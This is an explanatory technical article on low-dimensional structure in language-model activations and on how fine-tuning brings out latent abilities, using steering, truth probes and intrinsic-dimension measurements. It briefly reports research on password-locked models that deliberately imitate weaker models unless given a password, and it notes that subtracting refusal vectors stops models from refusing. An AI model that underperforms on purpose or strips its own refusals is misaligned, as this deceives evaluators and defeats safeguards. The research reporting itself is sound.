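# Low-dimensional subspaces in pretrained models and how fine-tuning draws out latent knowledge

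## Background: representations, fine-tuning and latent knowledge

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers first train it on a very large body of text (pretraining), then train it further on much less data to behave in a particular way (fine-tuning). A model that fails at a task sometimes becomes competent at it after fine-tuning that uses only a few examples or changes only a tiny fraction of its parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). One explanation is that the model already had the ability from pretraining, along a few directions of its internal activity, and fine-tuning only brought it out. Researchers have tested this idea mostly on open models of up to about 35 billion parameters.

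### From text to activations

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, describe this passage as a stream. Each layer has two main parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward network, which works on each position separately. Both read the current vector, compute another of the same length and add it back. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), with the labels spelled out,

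$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feedforward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, also called the representation. After the last layer the model rescales the activation and multiplies it by one more matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. Each token in its input therefore traces a path through a 4,096-dimensional space, and that path depends on context. The token "bank" always starts from the same vector, but after a mention of a pond, attention can add information that distinguishes a river's edge from a financial institution.

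The weights are the numbers in the matrices that do this work. They are the same for every input and change only during training. Even small models have many weights. In the original transformer, activations had 512 numbers and the feedforward network was 2,048 wide, so each of the two feedforward matrices in a layer had about a million weights.

### What each kind of training changes

Pretraining adjusts all the model's weights, from the token vectors to the last layer (*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, 2025). The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Backpropagation computes how a small change in each weight would lower that loss. The resulting base model gives probability $p_0(y|x)$ to a response $y$ after a prompt $x$.

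Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues with the same kind of loss on example answers. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{demo}}}\left[\log p_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $p_{\text{demo}}$ for the distribution of example answers. Nothing in the formula fixes where the examples come from. People may have written them, or a stronger model or a search program may have produced them, in which case they can carry information that the base model lacks.

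Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model on its own outputs, weighted by a reward. In a common form the trainer looks for the distribution $q$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(q(y|x)\,\|\,p_0(y|x)\right)$$

Here $R$ is the reward, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far $q$ has moved from the base model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The best $q$ is proportional to $p_0(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$, so RL of this form multiplies the base model's probabilities, and an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. Suppose a base model gives the right answer 1% of the time and a wrong one 99% of the time, with rewards of 1 and 0 and $\beta = 0.2$. The right answer's probability is multiplied by $e^5 \approx 148$ and, after rescaling, ends up at about 60%. A benchmark would show a large gain, although the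 base model could already produce the answer.

SFT and RL change a model's weights, and through them its activations. Prompting and steering don't change the weights. Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model is running (Braun, 2026, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*).

### Directions, subspaces, projections and rank

A three-dimensional example is enough to show the geometry. Let $h = (5, 5, 2)$ be an activation. A direction is a vector of length one, such as $u = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. In this example, $u$ tracks how positive a text is, and another direction, $v = (0, 0, 1)$, tracks how French it is.

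The projection of $h$ onto $u$ is the part of $h$ that lies along $u$. Its size is the sum of the products of matching entries: $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 5 + 0 \times 2 = 7$. Along $v$ the size is 2. What remains is $w = (0.8, -0.6, 0)$, which is perpendicular to both, so that

$$h = 7u + 2v + 1w$$

The subspace spanned by $u$ and $v$ is the plane of all their linear combinations, and the projection of $h$ onto it is $7u + 2v = (4.2, 5.6, 2)$. Adding $3u$ to the activation raises the reading for positivity from 7 to 10 and leaves the reading for French unchanged, because the two directions are perpendicular.

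Interpretability researchers often picture real activations this way, as a sum of vectors, one for each concept. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a formal version. Whether a given concept has a single direction has to be tested. For example, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that in some models the days of the week lie on a circle, which needs two dimensions.

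Rank is a property of matrices, and it matters here because fine-tuning changes weight matrices. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that its outputs can take. Consider the update

$$\Delta W = v u^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The update maps $h$ to $(0, 0, 7)$, which is $7v$. Its output lies along $v$ for every input, so its rank is one. The update measures how positive the text is and pushes the activation towards French by that amount. It leaves an activation unchanged if the activation has no component along $u$. A square matrix with 4,096 dimensions has almost 16.8 million entries, but two vectors totalling 8,192 numbers are enough to specify any rank-one update to it.

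### Latent knowledge, elicitation and teaching

Latent knowledge is information or ability that a model holds but does not reliably show in its ordinary outputs. Fine-tuning is called elicitation when it makes the model show latent knowledge, and teaching when it adds something the model did not hold. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that both can start from the same zero-shot performance, which is the model's score on a task without worked examples or training for that task.

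A small puzzle based on one of their toy models shows how. Eight symbols are arranged in a circle, and the task is to replace a symbol with the one five places ahead. Model A has rules for carrying out all eight possible shifts, including zero, but no information about which one the task requires, so it spreads its probability evenly over them. Model B has no shift rules and spreads its probability evenly over the eight symbols. Both models give the right answer one time in eight, and both have a loss of $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits per question.

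Both models are then trained on a single example, in which symbol 2 becomes symbol 7. Of the rules model A already has, only the shift by five fits, so training selects that rule and the model answers every later question correctly. Model B has no rules to select from, so it learns only that one answer and still scores one in eight on the other seven symbols.

Model A is an ideal learner, and fine-tuning by small weight changes is messier, but real prompts leave a similar ambiguity. Donoway and colleagues note that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all defensible responses to a question about 2 + 2, and one example may be enough to show which the task calls for. *Bits That Count* reports that when a language model already has an ability, a few bits in a single example in many cases unlock a large fraction of its best performance. Researchers can also create the puzzle's situation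 on purpose. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes language models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Without the password, an evaluator would see roughly the weaker model's scores.

Researchers disagree about how much of fine-tuning is elicitation. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) cites recent work for the view that base models have already learned strong capabilities and that later training adds little. Li and Liu are rightly more cautious. They argue that a performance gain alone cannot show which process produced it, and they consider what a model can practically produce within a finite budget. If an answer appears once in a hundred samples, the model can already reach it, so training that makes it common counts as elicitation. But an answer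 that depends on a long chain of improbable steps may be out of reach, even though softmax gives it a probability above zero. On this view, whether an answer is latent depends on the budget. Repeated sampling is also a weak test when there are few possible answers, since models A and B would each produce the right symbol about once in eight tries.

The score after training can be just as uninformative. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), which followed a model as it learned the identifiers of medical terms, observes that two fine-tuned models may reach similar accuracy through different mixtures of early memorization, late learning and forgetting. The problem also arises outside the laboratory. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that latent capabilities have sometimes been discovered long after a model's release.

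Someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a dangerous ability that is latent in a model, and a test that only asks the model to try will understate what it could be made to do. If the ability is absent, that person has to supply the missing information, which is a higher and more predictable barrier.

### Gap recovered

To compare methods of fine-tuning, researchers often report how much of a possible improvement each one achieves:

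$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{tuned} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports an experiment in which a weak model scored 11.4% and a stronger model had a ceiling of 19.6%. The stronger model reached 16.8% when trained on the weak model's labels, recovering $(16.8 - 11.4)/(19.6 - 11.4)$, or about 66%, of the gap. A refined version of the training reached 21.2%, or about 120% of the gap. Recovery can exceed 100% because the "ceiling" is only the score of one reference method.

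The baseline needs as much attention. In work on weak supervision it is usually the weak supervisor's score, a definition that *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) restates. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead uses the pretrained model's score as the baseline and full fine-tuning as the ceiling. This choice can change the result a great deal, so percentages from studies with different baselines are not directly comparable. If the stronger model in the example had scored 15% before any training, the same 16.8% would amount to 39% of the gap measured from that baseline. If it had scored 5%, the figure would be 81%.

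A method that recovers a large share of the performance gap is not necessarily the best option. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) also compares against fine-tuning the strong model directly on a small set of true labels, which may work better than training it on the weak model's output.

### Three meanings of "low-dimensional"

Researchers use "low-dimensional" for three different claims about fine-tuning, and arguments often slide from one to another:

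- **Activations:** a concept occupies few directions of activation space. As Lee and colleagues insist, such a claim has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, definition of the concept and dataset.
- **Weight updates:** training can succeed while it moves the weights in only a few dimensions. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of free parameters with which training reaches a set performance.
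- **Information:** the model has to absorb few bits from the training data, a quantity that Donoway and colleagues measure as excess description length.

Even when a model's activations are compact, fine-tuning may require a large update or a large amount of new information. Suppose a model represents the country under discussion in a handful of directions, and the task is to output a three-digit code newly assigned at random to each of 200 countries. Each code carries about 10 bits, so fine-tuning has to store about 2,000 bits and needs enough free parameters to hold them.

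Small parameter updates reveal little about activations. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the gap between the pretrained and the fully fine-tuned model. Those parameters were not selected to match a concept, and changing one weight can affect many directions in later layers' activations. The number of trained parameters limits how much information an update can hold, but only loosely. A 32-bit parameter can hold at most 32 bits, so 10,000 of them could in principle hold 320,000 bits. Donoway and colleagues note that training rarely comes near that bound.

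Learning a small amount of information can still involve many dimensions. Three bits are enough to pick one of eight rules, but the model may need hundreds of activation directions to carry out the chosen rule, and ordinary fine-tuning on one example can alter nearly every weight. Any finished update is a single vector in weight space and so lies on a line. The claim that weight updates are low-dimensional is therefore meaningful only if researchers choose the small subspace before training or measure the rank of the change in each matrix. A subspace chosen in advance might contain no good solution for any of the eight rules. Connecting claims about information, activations and weight updates requires a further argument, such as showing that the gradient of the training loss lies mostly within the subspace that represents the concept.

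## Concept directions and subspaces in pretrained activations

Researchers can directly test whether a concept occupies only a few directions of activation space by recording an open model's activations, changing them while the model runs, and observing the effect on its output.

### Finding a direction

The simplest method needs two sets of prompts, one with the concept and one without. The researcher runs both through the model, records the activation at a chosen layer and token, and subtracts one average from the other:

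$$v = \frac{1}{|S_1|}\sum_{h \in S_1} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|S_0|}\sum_{h \in S_0} h$$

$S_1$ contains the activations from prompts with the concept, and $S_0$ contains those from prompts without it. Dividing $v$ by its length gives a direction. Suppose the prompts with the concept produce (6, 1) and (8, 3), and the prompts without it produce (2, 1) and (4, 3). The averages are (7, 2) and (3, 2), so their difference is $v = (4, 0)$. The second coordinate varies in the same way in both sets, so it cancels when the averages are subtracted.

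A linear probe is a classifier trained on the same labelled activations. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use the form

$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h-\mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation in the training set. Training chooses $w$, and $w$ then serves as the concept's direction.

A difference of means and a probe can give different directions. Suppose the first number in an activation is the concept plus some noise, and the second is the same noise. The difference of means is (1, 0). A probe does better with (1, −1), because the subtraction cancels the noise. But adding (1, −1) to an activation is a poor way to change the concept, since it also changes the second number, which doesn't depend on the concept.

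Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC (or AUC), the chance that it gives a random positive example a higher reading than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. They need to compute the AUROC on examples outside the training set, because a linear probe with 4,096 inputs can usually fit any labels, even random ones, if it has fewer training examples than inputs. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) adds a stricter control by repeating the procedure with shuffled labels. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, a single truth axis scored 0.938 on held-out statements, compared with an average of 0.588 with shuffled labels. The shuffled average is above 0.5 because the procedure can pick its best layer.

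A probe can also pass these checks by doing the task itself. Suppose a model's activation only lists the three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ in a statement like "37 + 15 = 52". A probe that can square its inputs could learn to compute $(a+b-c)^2$ and check for zero, so it would recognize correct sums even if the model had never added anything. A linear probe can't do this, because $a+b-c$ is zero for correct sums and may be positive or negative for wrong ones, so no single threshold separates them. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although even they can combine features that the model never combines.

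### Adding and removing it

Even a sound probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers also steer the model by replacing $h$ with $h + \varepsilon v$, usually at many layers, with a separate vector for each. A positive $\varepsilon$ strengthens the concept and a negative one suppresses it.

Removing a direction from an activation means subtracting that activation's own component along the direction, so the amount subtracted varies between activations. The earlier activation $h = (5, 5, 2)$ has a component of 7 along the positivity direction $u = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Removing $u$ leaves $h - 7u = (0.8, -0.6, 2)$, whose component along $u$ is zero. Subtracting a fixed $7u$ from every activation would instead move a neutral text from 0 to −7.

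If steering works, later layers respond to the direction, but the model may still rarely use it, since strong steering can create activations that no ordinary text produces. Removing the direction is the better test of whether the model normally relies on it, provided that the model's other abilities survive. Refusal is the best-known case of suppression. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) describes how subtracting refusal vectors during a run can stop a model from refusing requests. Steering also affects habits of reasoning, such as backtracking from a mistaken step.

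### Steering 512 concepts

The broadest evidence comes from *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, which Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Enric Boix-Adserà and Mikhail Belkin published in Science in February 2026. They looked for 512 concepts in five classes: fears, types of expert, moods, personas and fondness for particular places. To find the concept of a conspiracy theorist, for example, the team would compare activations from 100 prompts about conspiracies with activations from 100 other prompts, according to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*. Finding and steering a concept took fewer than 500 training samples and less than a minute on one A100 GPU, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026). The method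 also worked in Chinese and Hindi, though the team could test only open models.

Their tool, the recursive feature machine, fits a flexible predictor $f$ of the concept label and then asks which changes to the activation would alter the prediction most. It averages the products of the gradients,

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(h_i)\,\nabla f(h_i)^{\top}$$

and uses $M$ to refit the predictor, several times over. The eigenvector of $M$ with the largest eigenvalue, which is the direction of greatest sensitivity, becomes the steering vector for that layer. Further eigenvectors are available for concepts that need more than one direction.

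In an earlier version of the work, *Aggregate and conquer* (2025), Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues steered models to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript. They ran 15 of the translations that their judge, GPT-4o, had given top marks, and 14 worked without changes. They could also shift product reviews gradually from hostile to enthusiastic by changing $\varepsilon$, which suggests that the model represents sentiment on a continuous scale.

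How often does steering succeed? Davarmanesh and colleagues, who include one of the Science study's authors, reran its 512-concept test on Llama-3.1-8B. They put five questions to the steered model for each concept, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed it. With the study's original settings the success rate was 49.3%. Those settings read activations at the token that closes the header before the model's reply. Other choices gave very different results:

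| Concept class | Closing token (original) | Opening token | Token chosen by attention | Same, with graded labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 10.3% | 74.5% | 72.7% | 91.5% |
| Places | 20.0% | 76.7% | 77.9% | 95.6% |
| Personas | 62.5% | 46.4% | 62.7% | 93.6% |
| Experts | 54.7% | 36.3% | 78.6% | 96.5% |
| Moods | 99.0% | 72.5% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| Average | 49.3% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 94.8% |

The last two columns use the team's own method. At each layer, it picks the token that attends most to the phrase introducing the concept. The version in the final column also grades each training example by the strength of that attention. The choice of token mattered more than the use of a recursive feature machine. With the attention-chosen token, a plain difference of means averaged 74.4%, close to the recursive feature machine's 78.2%. A failure to steer may therefore come from the choice of token,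 so it is only weak evidence that a concept has no direction.

The success rates are generous because the researchers counted the best answer to each question over several values of $\varepsilon$, and because questions such as "What is the scariest thing in the world?" invite the topic that the judge is looking for. The Science study reports that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable", but in the follow-up the order of two 70-billion-parameter models depends on the labels. With yes-or-no labels, Llama-3.1 scored 83.0% and the newer Llama-3.3 scored 74.7%, but with graded labels Llama-3.3 scored higher.

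The vector for fear of marriage comes from prompts that instruct the model to personify someone with that fear. The model can therefore already play the part when asked, and the vector reproduces the effect without the instruction. This is good evidence that a small change in activations can control a complex behaviour, but weaker evidence of latent abilities that prompting cannot elicit, except in cases like refusal.

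Beaglehole and colleagues claim that models' activations contain knowledge that their answers don't express. On a test of recognizing false answers, their best detector reached 93.8% accuracy using Llama-3.1-8B's activations, while the same model reached 60.0% when asked directly. But the detector was trained on labelled examples, which the model wasn't given. When the researchers reused directions from question answering to detect falsehoods more generally, their best detector scored 84.6% and the model 76.8%. Part of the 33.8-point gap on the first test probably arose because the detector had learned what errors look like in that dataset.

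They also note that a direction that separates English from Chinese need not turn English into Chinese when added. In the example above, (1, −1) was the better detector, but (1, 0) was the better vector to add. In practice the same direction often works for both, and they call the reason a fundamental open question.

### Truth directions and how far they transfer

Truth is a convenient test case because statements have clear labels. Early work, reviewed by Poulis and colleagues, found a direction that separated true from false statements. In 2024 Levinstein and Herrmann showed that existing truth classifiers failed on negated versions of the same statements. The same year, Bürger and colleagues proposed that the classifiers failed because the model represents truth in a plane.

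Let $t_A$ be the difference of means between true and false affirmative statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". Let $t_N$ be the same difference for negated statements. Two combinations span the plane:

$$t_G \propto t_A + t_N, \qquad t_P \propto t_A - t_N$$

The general direction $t_G$ points from false to true whether or not a statement is negated, while the polarity direction $t_P$ reverses when the statement contains "not". Suppose the step from false to true is $t_A = (1, 2)$ for affirmative statements and $t_N = (1, -2)$ for negated ones, so that $t_G$ lies along the first axis and $t_P$ along the second. A probe along $t_A$ separates true from false affirmative statements well. On negated statements, however, the step from false to true changes the probe's output by $t_A \cdot t_N = 1 - 4 = -3$, so it ranks false statements above true ones. A probe along $t_G$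 ranks true statements above false ones in both cases.

Poulis and colleagues found this reversal in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on simple statements about cities were nearly perfect on those statements but had an AUROC near zero on the negated ones. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. After that, the general direction accounted for more than the polarity direction. The plane therefore looks like a stage in the computation where the model has only partly combined the fact with the "not".

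The right layer also depends on the task. Truth became readable in later layers for arithmetic and for statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five cities. With only two cities, it became readable in early layers, probably because the model could compare two facts without counting.

Even within one kind of statement, a single axis can miss part of the signal. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, a full linear probe scored 0.989 and the single axis scored 0.938. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted separate directions for "true" and "false" and measured their effective rank, a count of independent directions that can be fractional. For two directions, the maximum is 2, and exact opposites would give a value close to 1. The measured values were 1.73 and 1.93 for two kinds of probe.

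Transfer between tasks is harder. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven datasets and three models of up to 8 billion parameters to recognize whether a model's own answer was correct, rather than whether a statement in the prompt was true. The probes transferred among general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed to transfer between subjects such as biology and mathematics. No weighted sum of the probes from six datasets could match a probe trained on the seventh.

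"Orthogonal" overstates the geometry. The team counts a cosine similarity below 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so many of the probes may share a small but real component. Probes can also point in different directions because the noise differs between tasks, even when the difference of means is the same, as the (1, −1) example showed. The probes' failure to transfer doesn't depend on either point. Azizian and colleagues also found that one probe trained on all seven datasets together performed almost as well as the specialized ones, and that adding up the seven separate probes worked about as well. Training can therefore combine separate directions into a "general" truth direction, so finding one would not show that the model has a general concept of truth.

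*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compares models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B and proposes that transfer across negation depends more on the model than on the probe. Poulis and colleagues report that it found strong transfer across simple logical changes and weaker transfer to question-answering datasets. The evidence fits a family of related directions for recalling facts, with separate directions for tasks that need several steps. If so, fine-tuning that brings out truthful answers on one kind of question might not change the model's behaviour on another.

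### Counting dimensions

A concept direction is one line in a much larger space, and researchers also want to know how many dimensions a set of activations occupies overall. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular axes and the variance of the activations along each. These variances are the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the covariance matrix. The participation ratio turns them into a single number:

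$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

For eigenvalues 4, 4, 1 and 1, the participation ratio is $10^2/34$, or about 2.9. It would be 4 if all four eigenvalues were equal, and 1 if only one were non-zero.

Directions with little variance barely affect the participation ratio. Adding a fifth axis with an eigenvalue of 0.1 raises the ratio in the example from 2.94 to 3.00, even if that axis carries the one distinction a task needs. This matters for truth because, when Azizian and colleagues plotted activations from their seven datasets, the points clustered by task, and the difference between right and wrong answers was secondary. So a low participation ratio doesn't show that a model has only a few concepts available.

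Comparing a network before and after fine-tuning requires a second measure, the effective number of shared dimensions, which estimates how many principal axes two sets of activations have in common. The participation ratio may fall just as far whether fine-tuning keeps two of the original axes and drops the rest or replaces them all with two new ones. Nearly all the remaining dimensions are shared in the first case, but few are in the second.

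### How pretraining shapes what fine-tuning uses

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) uses a diagonal linear network to analyze when a network should reuse what it learned in pretraining. Apart from a device for handling signs, each input dimension $d$ has one first-layer weight $w_d$ and one output weight $v_d$, and the network multiplies that input by their product $\beta_d$. Pretraining sets the first-layer weights. Fine-tuning starts from these weights, resets the output weights to a chosen size, and then trains both layers.

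With fewer examples than dimensions, many settings of $\beta$ fit the fine-tuning data perfectly. Gradient descent settles on the one with the lowest value of a certain penalty, and pretraining changes the penalty. In one limiting case it becomes

$$\sum_d \frac{\beta_{\text{FT},d}^2}{|\beta_{\text{PT},d}|}$$

where PT stands for pretraining and FT for fine-tuning. Suppose there are two dimensions, with pretrained coefficients of 1 and 0.01, and a single training example, which requires $\beta_1 + \beta_2 = 1$. The example itself gives no reason to prefer either dimension. The lowest penalty comes from $\beta_1 \approx 0.99$ and $\beta_2 \approx 0.01$, so training puts almost everything on the dimension that pretraining had already developed. If the penalty ignored pretraining and simply added the squares, each dimension would get 0.5.

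The theory distinguishes four regimes by two properties, whether training prefers pretrained dimensions and whether it prefers to use few dimensions:

- In the lazy, pretraining-dependent regime, which the formula describes, the network prefers pretrained dimensions but spreads its solution over them.
- In the rich, pretraining-independent regime it looks for a solution with few dimensions and ignores which ones pretraining used.
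- In the lazy, pretraining-independent regime it has neither preference, and pretraining is wasted.
- In the rich, pretraining-dependent regime it has some of both preferences and tends to pick out a few of the inherited dimensions.

Anguita and colleagues prove that a network cannot have both preferences at full strength, so the best balance depends on the task. A new task that uses a small subset of the pretrained dimensions benefits from the rich, pretraining-dependent regime. The scale of the initial weights determines the regime, and making the weights smaller in the early layers than in the later ones moves the network towards using fewer dimensions.

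In that regime, fine-tuning should lower the participation ratio, and the number of shared dimensions should nearly equal this lower value, because almost all the remaining dimensions were inherited from pretraining. To test this, Anguita and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, on 98 of the 100 classes in the CIFAR-100 photograph collection and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating the experiment for fifty random choices of classes. Starting pretraining with smaller weights in the early layers improved accuracy on new images after fine-tuning, although the order of the individual settings was not always consistent. Larger weights throughout the network reduced accuracy. Shrinking the output layer before fine-tuning helped when the number of examples was moderate. All three adjustments could produce the predicted pattern in the last layer, more clearly in some cases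 than in others.

Smaller early weights also helped when the new task was to tell apart two classes of house-number photographs, and in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic. None of these networks was a pretrained language model, and fine-tuning a language model does not usually reset its output layer. The overlap with the pretrained dimensions is more informative than the drop in the number of dimensions, which is unsurprising because telling two classes apart needs very few.

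### Signal outside the inherited subspace

Inheriting a subspace is a disadvantage when the new task needs information outside it. *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé et al., 2026) analyses a simple case in which pretraining keeps only the $m$ axes along which unlabelled data varies most. A linear regression then learns the new task from labelled data, using only those axes.

Suppose the correct answer is $3x_1 + 4x_2$ and the representation retains only $x_1$. The regression cannot learn the coefficient 4, however many labelled examples it has. That coefficient accounts for 16/25, or 64%, of the squared length of the target vector (3, 4). If $x_2$ tends to be about half of $x_1$, then $x_1$ partly predicts $x_2$, and the regression estimates a coefficient of about $3 + 4 \times 0.5 = 5$ for $x_1$. This is not the correct coefficient, but it predicts better than 3 as long as the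 correlation holds.

Discarding axes can still help, because every retained axis adds a coefficient to estimate. Njaradi and colleagues find that the smallest representations work best when unlabelled data is plentiful and labelled data is scarce. When unlabelled data is scarce, the leading axes are unreliable and keeping more of them works better. They report similar patterns with linear probes trained on pretrained language models. A proof about weak supervision also starts from a task subspace supplied by pretraining, so it matters how much of the task lies in that subspace.

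This analysis assumes that the encoder, the part of the network that produces the representation, stays fixed. Fine-tuning that updates earlier layers can rotate the retained axis. In the example, an encoder that computes $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$ instead of $x_1$ recovers the whole signal, since multiplying its output by five gives $3x_1 + 4x_2$. Replacing one retained axis this way is a rank-one change to the encoder's weight matrix. Such a small update can therefore move a model outside its inherited subspace, provided the missing input still reaches the updated layer.

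## How few free parameters fine-tuning needs

A rank-one update can be very effective when training is free to choose its direction. Researchers can instead choose a small random subspace of weight space before training and restrict the weight updates to it. The dimension of the smallest subspace that works gives an estimate of how many free parameters fine-tuning needs.

### Training in a random slice

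Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) introduced this method in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*. They wrote the $D$ weights of a network as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P\,\theta_d$$

where $\theta_0$ holds the starting weights, $\theta_d$ is a short list of $d$ trainable numbers, and $P$ is a $D \times d$ matrix that turns the short list into a change to all the weights. For fine-tuning, the procedure is as follows:

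1. Freeze the pretrained weights $\theta_0$.
2. Draw $P$ at random, scale each column to length one, and freeze it too.
3. Set $\theta_d$ to zero, so that training starts from the pretrained model.
4. Train only $\theta_d$. Each of its numbers moves the weights along one random direction.
5. Repeat with different values of $d$, and record the smallest one that reaches a chosen score.

A network with three weights shows why this can work. If a task requires only $w_1 = 2$, the solutions form a plane. Starting from (0, 0, 0), a random direction such as (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) reaches that plane after a step of $2/0.6 \approx 3.3$, so one trainable number, the step size, is enough. If the task also requires $w_2 = 1$, the solutions form a line, and the same direction never reaches it because $0.6t = 2$ and $0.64t = 1$ have no common solution. Adding a second random direction gives two equations in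 two unknowns, which almost always have a solution.

A task that fixes $k$ coordinates gives $k$ linear equations in $d$ unknowns. A random $d$-dimensional slice almost always contains a solution if $d \geq k$ and almost never does if $d < k$, regardless of the total number of weights. Li and colleagues checked this on a problem with 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100, where the first group had to add up to 1, the second to 2, and so on up to 10. That makes ten equations, and training first succeeded at $d = 10$.

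In a real network, the target is a region of weight space where the loss is low enough, not an exact list of coordinates. The number of dimensions a random slice needs to hit that region depends on the region's shape. If it is a ball of radius $\rho$ centred at distance $R$ from the starting weights, the slice needs about $D(1 - \rho^2/R^2)$ dimensions, where $D$ is the total number of parameters. Even when $\rho = R/2$, this is 75% of $D$. So if a few hundred dimensions are enough, the low-loss region must extend a long way in nearly every direction and be narrow in only a few.

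Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, made this precise. Seen from the starting weights, the low-loss region fills some part of the view, and a quantity called the Gaussian width, $w$, measures how much. The threshold is roughly

$$d^* \approx D - w^2$$

In experiments on small image classifiers, the chance of success jumped from near zero to near one around a threshold number of free parameters. A stricter target raised the threshold because the region of weights that met it was smaller. Training all the weights for a few steps before restricting them lowered the threshold, because the same region spans a wider angle from a closer starting point. An intrinsic dimension therefore depends on the target and the starting point as well as the task.

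### The first measurements on language models

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) extended the method to language models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They used the BERT and RoBERTa model families, which have up to a few hundred million parameters and learn by filling in missing words. A small extra layer, the classification head, turns their activations into a label.

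One test was MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, with about 3,700 sentence pairs. The other was QQP, the same task with about 363,000 pairs of questions. For RoBERTa-Large, an ordinary random matrix with $d = 1{,}000$ would have taken up 1.42 terabytes, so the team used the Fastfood transform, a structured random projection that doesn't require storing the whole matrix. They also tried a version that uses some of the $d$ numbers to scale the update separately in each layer.

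The table gives the smallest $d$ at which each model reached 90% of its score after full fine-tuning.

| Model | MRPC, with layer scaling | MRPC, without | QQP, with layer scaling | QQP, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 1,861 | 8,030 | 9,295 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 2,493 | 1,200 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 322 | 774 | 774 |

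The smallest set, 207 parameters, would fit in less than a kilobyte. The parameter counts include the classification head, which the team also trained inside the random subspace.

RoBERTa-Large and BERT-Base differ in both size and pretraining. On MRPC, BERT-Base needed 1,608 free parameters, RoBERTa-Base, which is similar in size but pretrained differently, needed 896, and RoBERTa-Large needed 207. Across a wider set of published models, including T5 and XLNet, bigger models generally needed fewer free parameters, but there were exceptions. Without layer scaling, for example, BERT-Large needed more than BERT-Base on MRPC. The comparison relied on published models, which also differ in how they were trained, because pretraining models of many sizes with one recipe would have cost too much.

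### Ninety percent of the score

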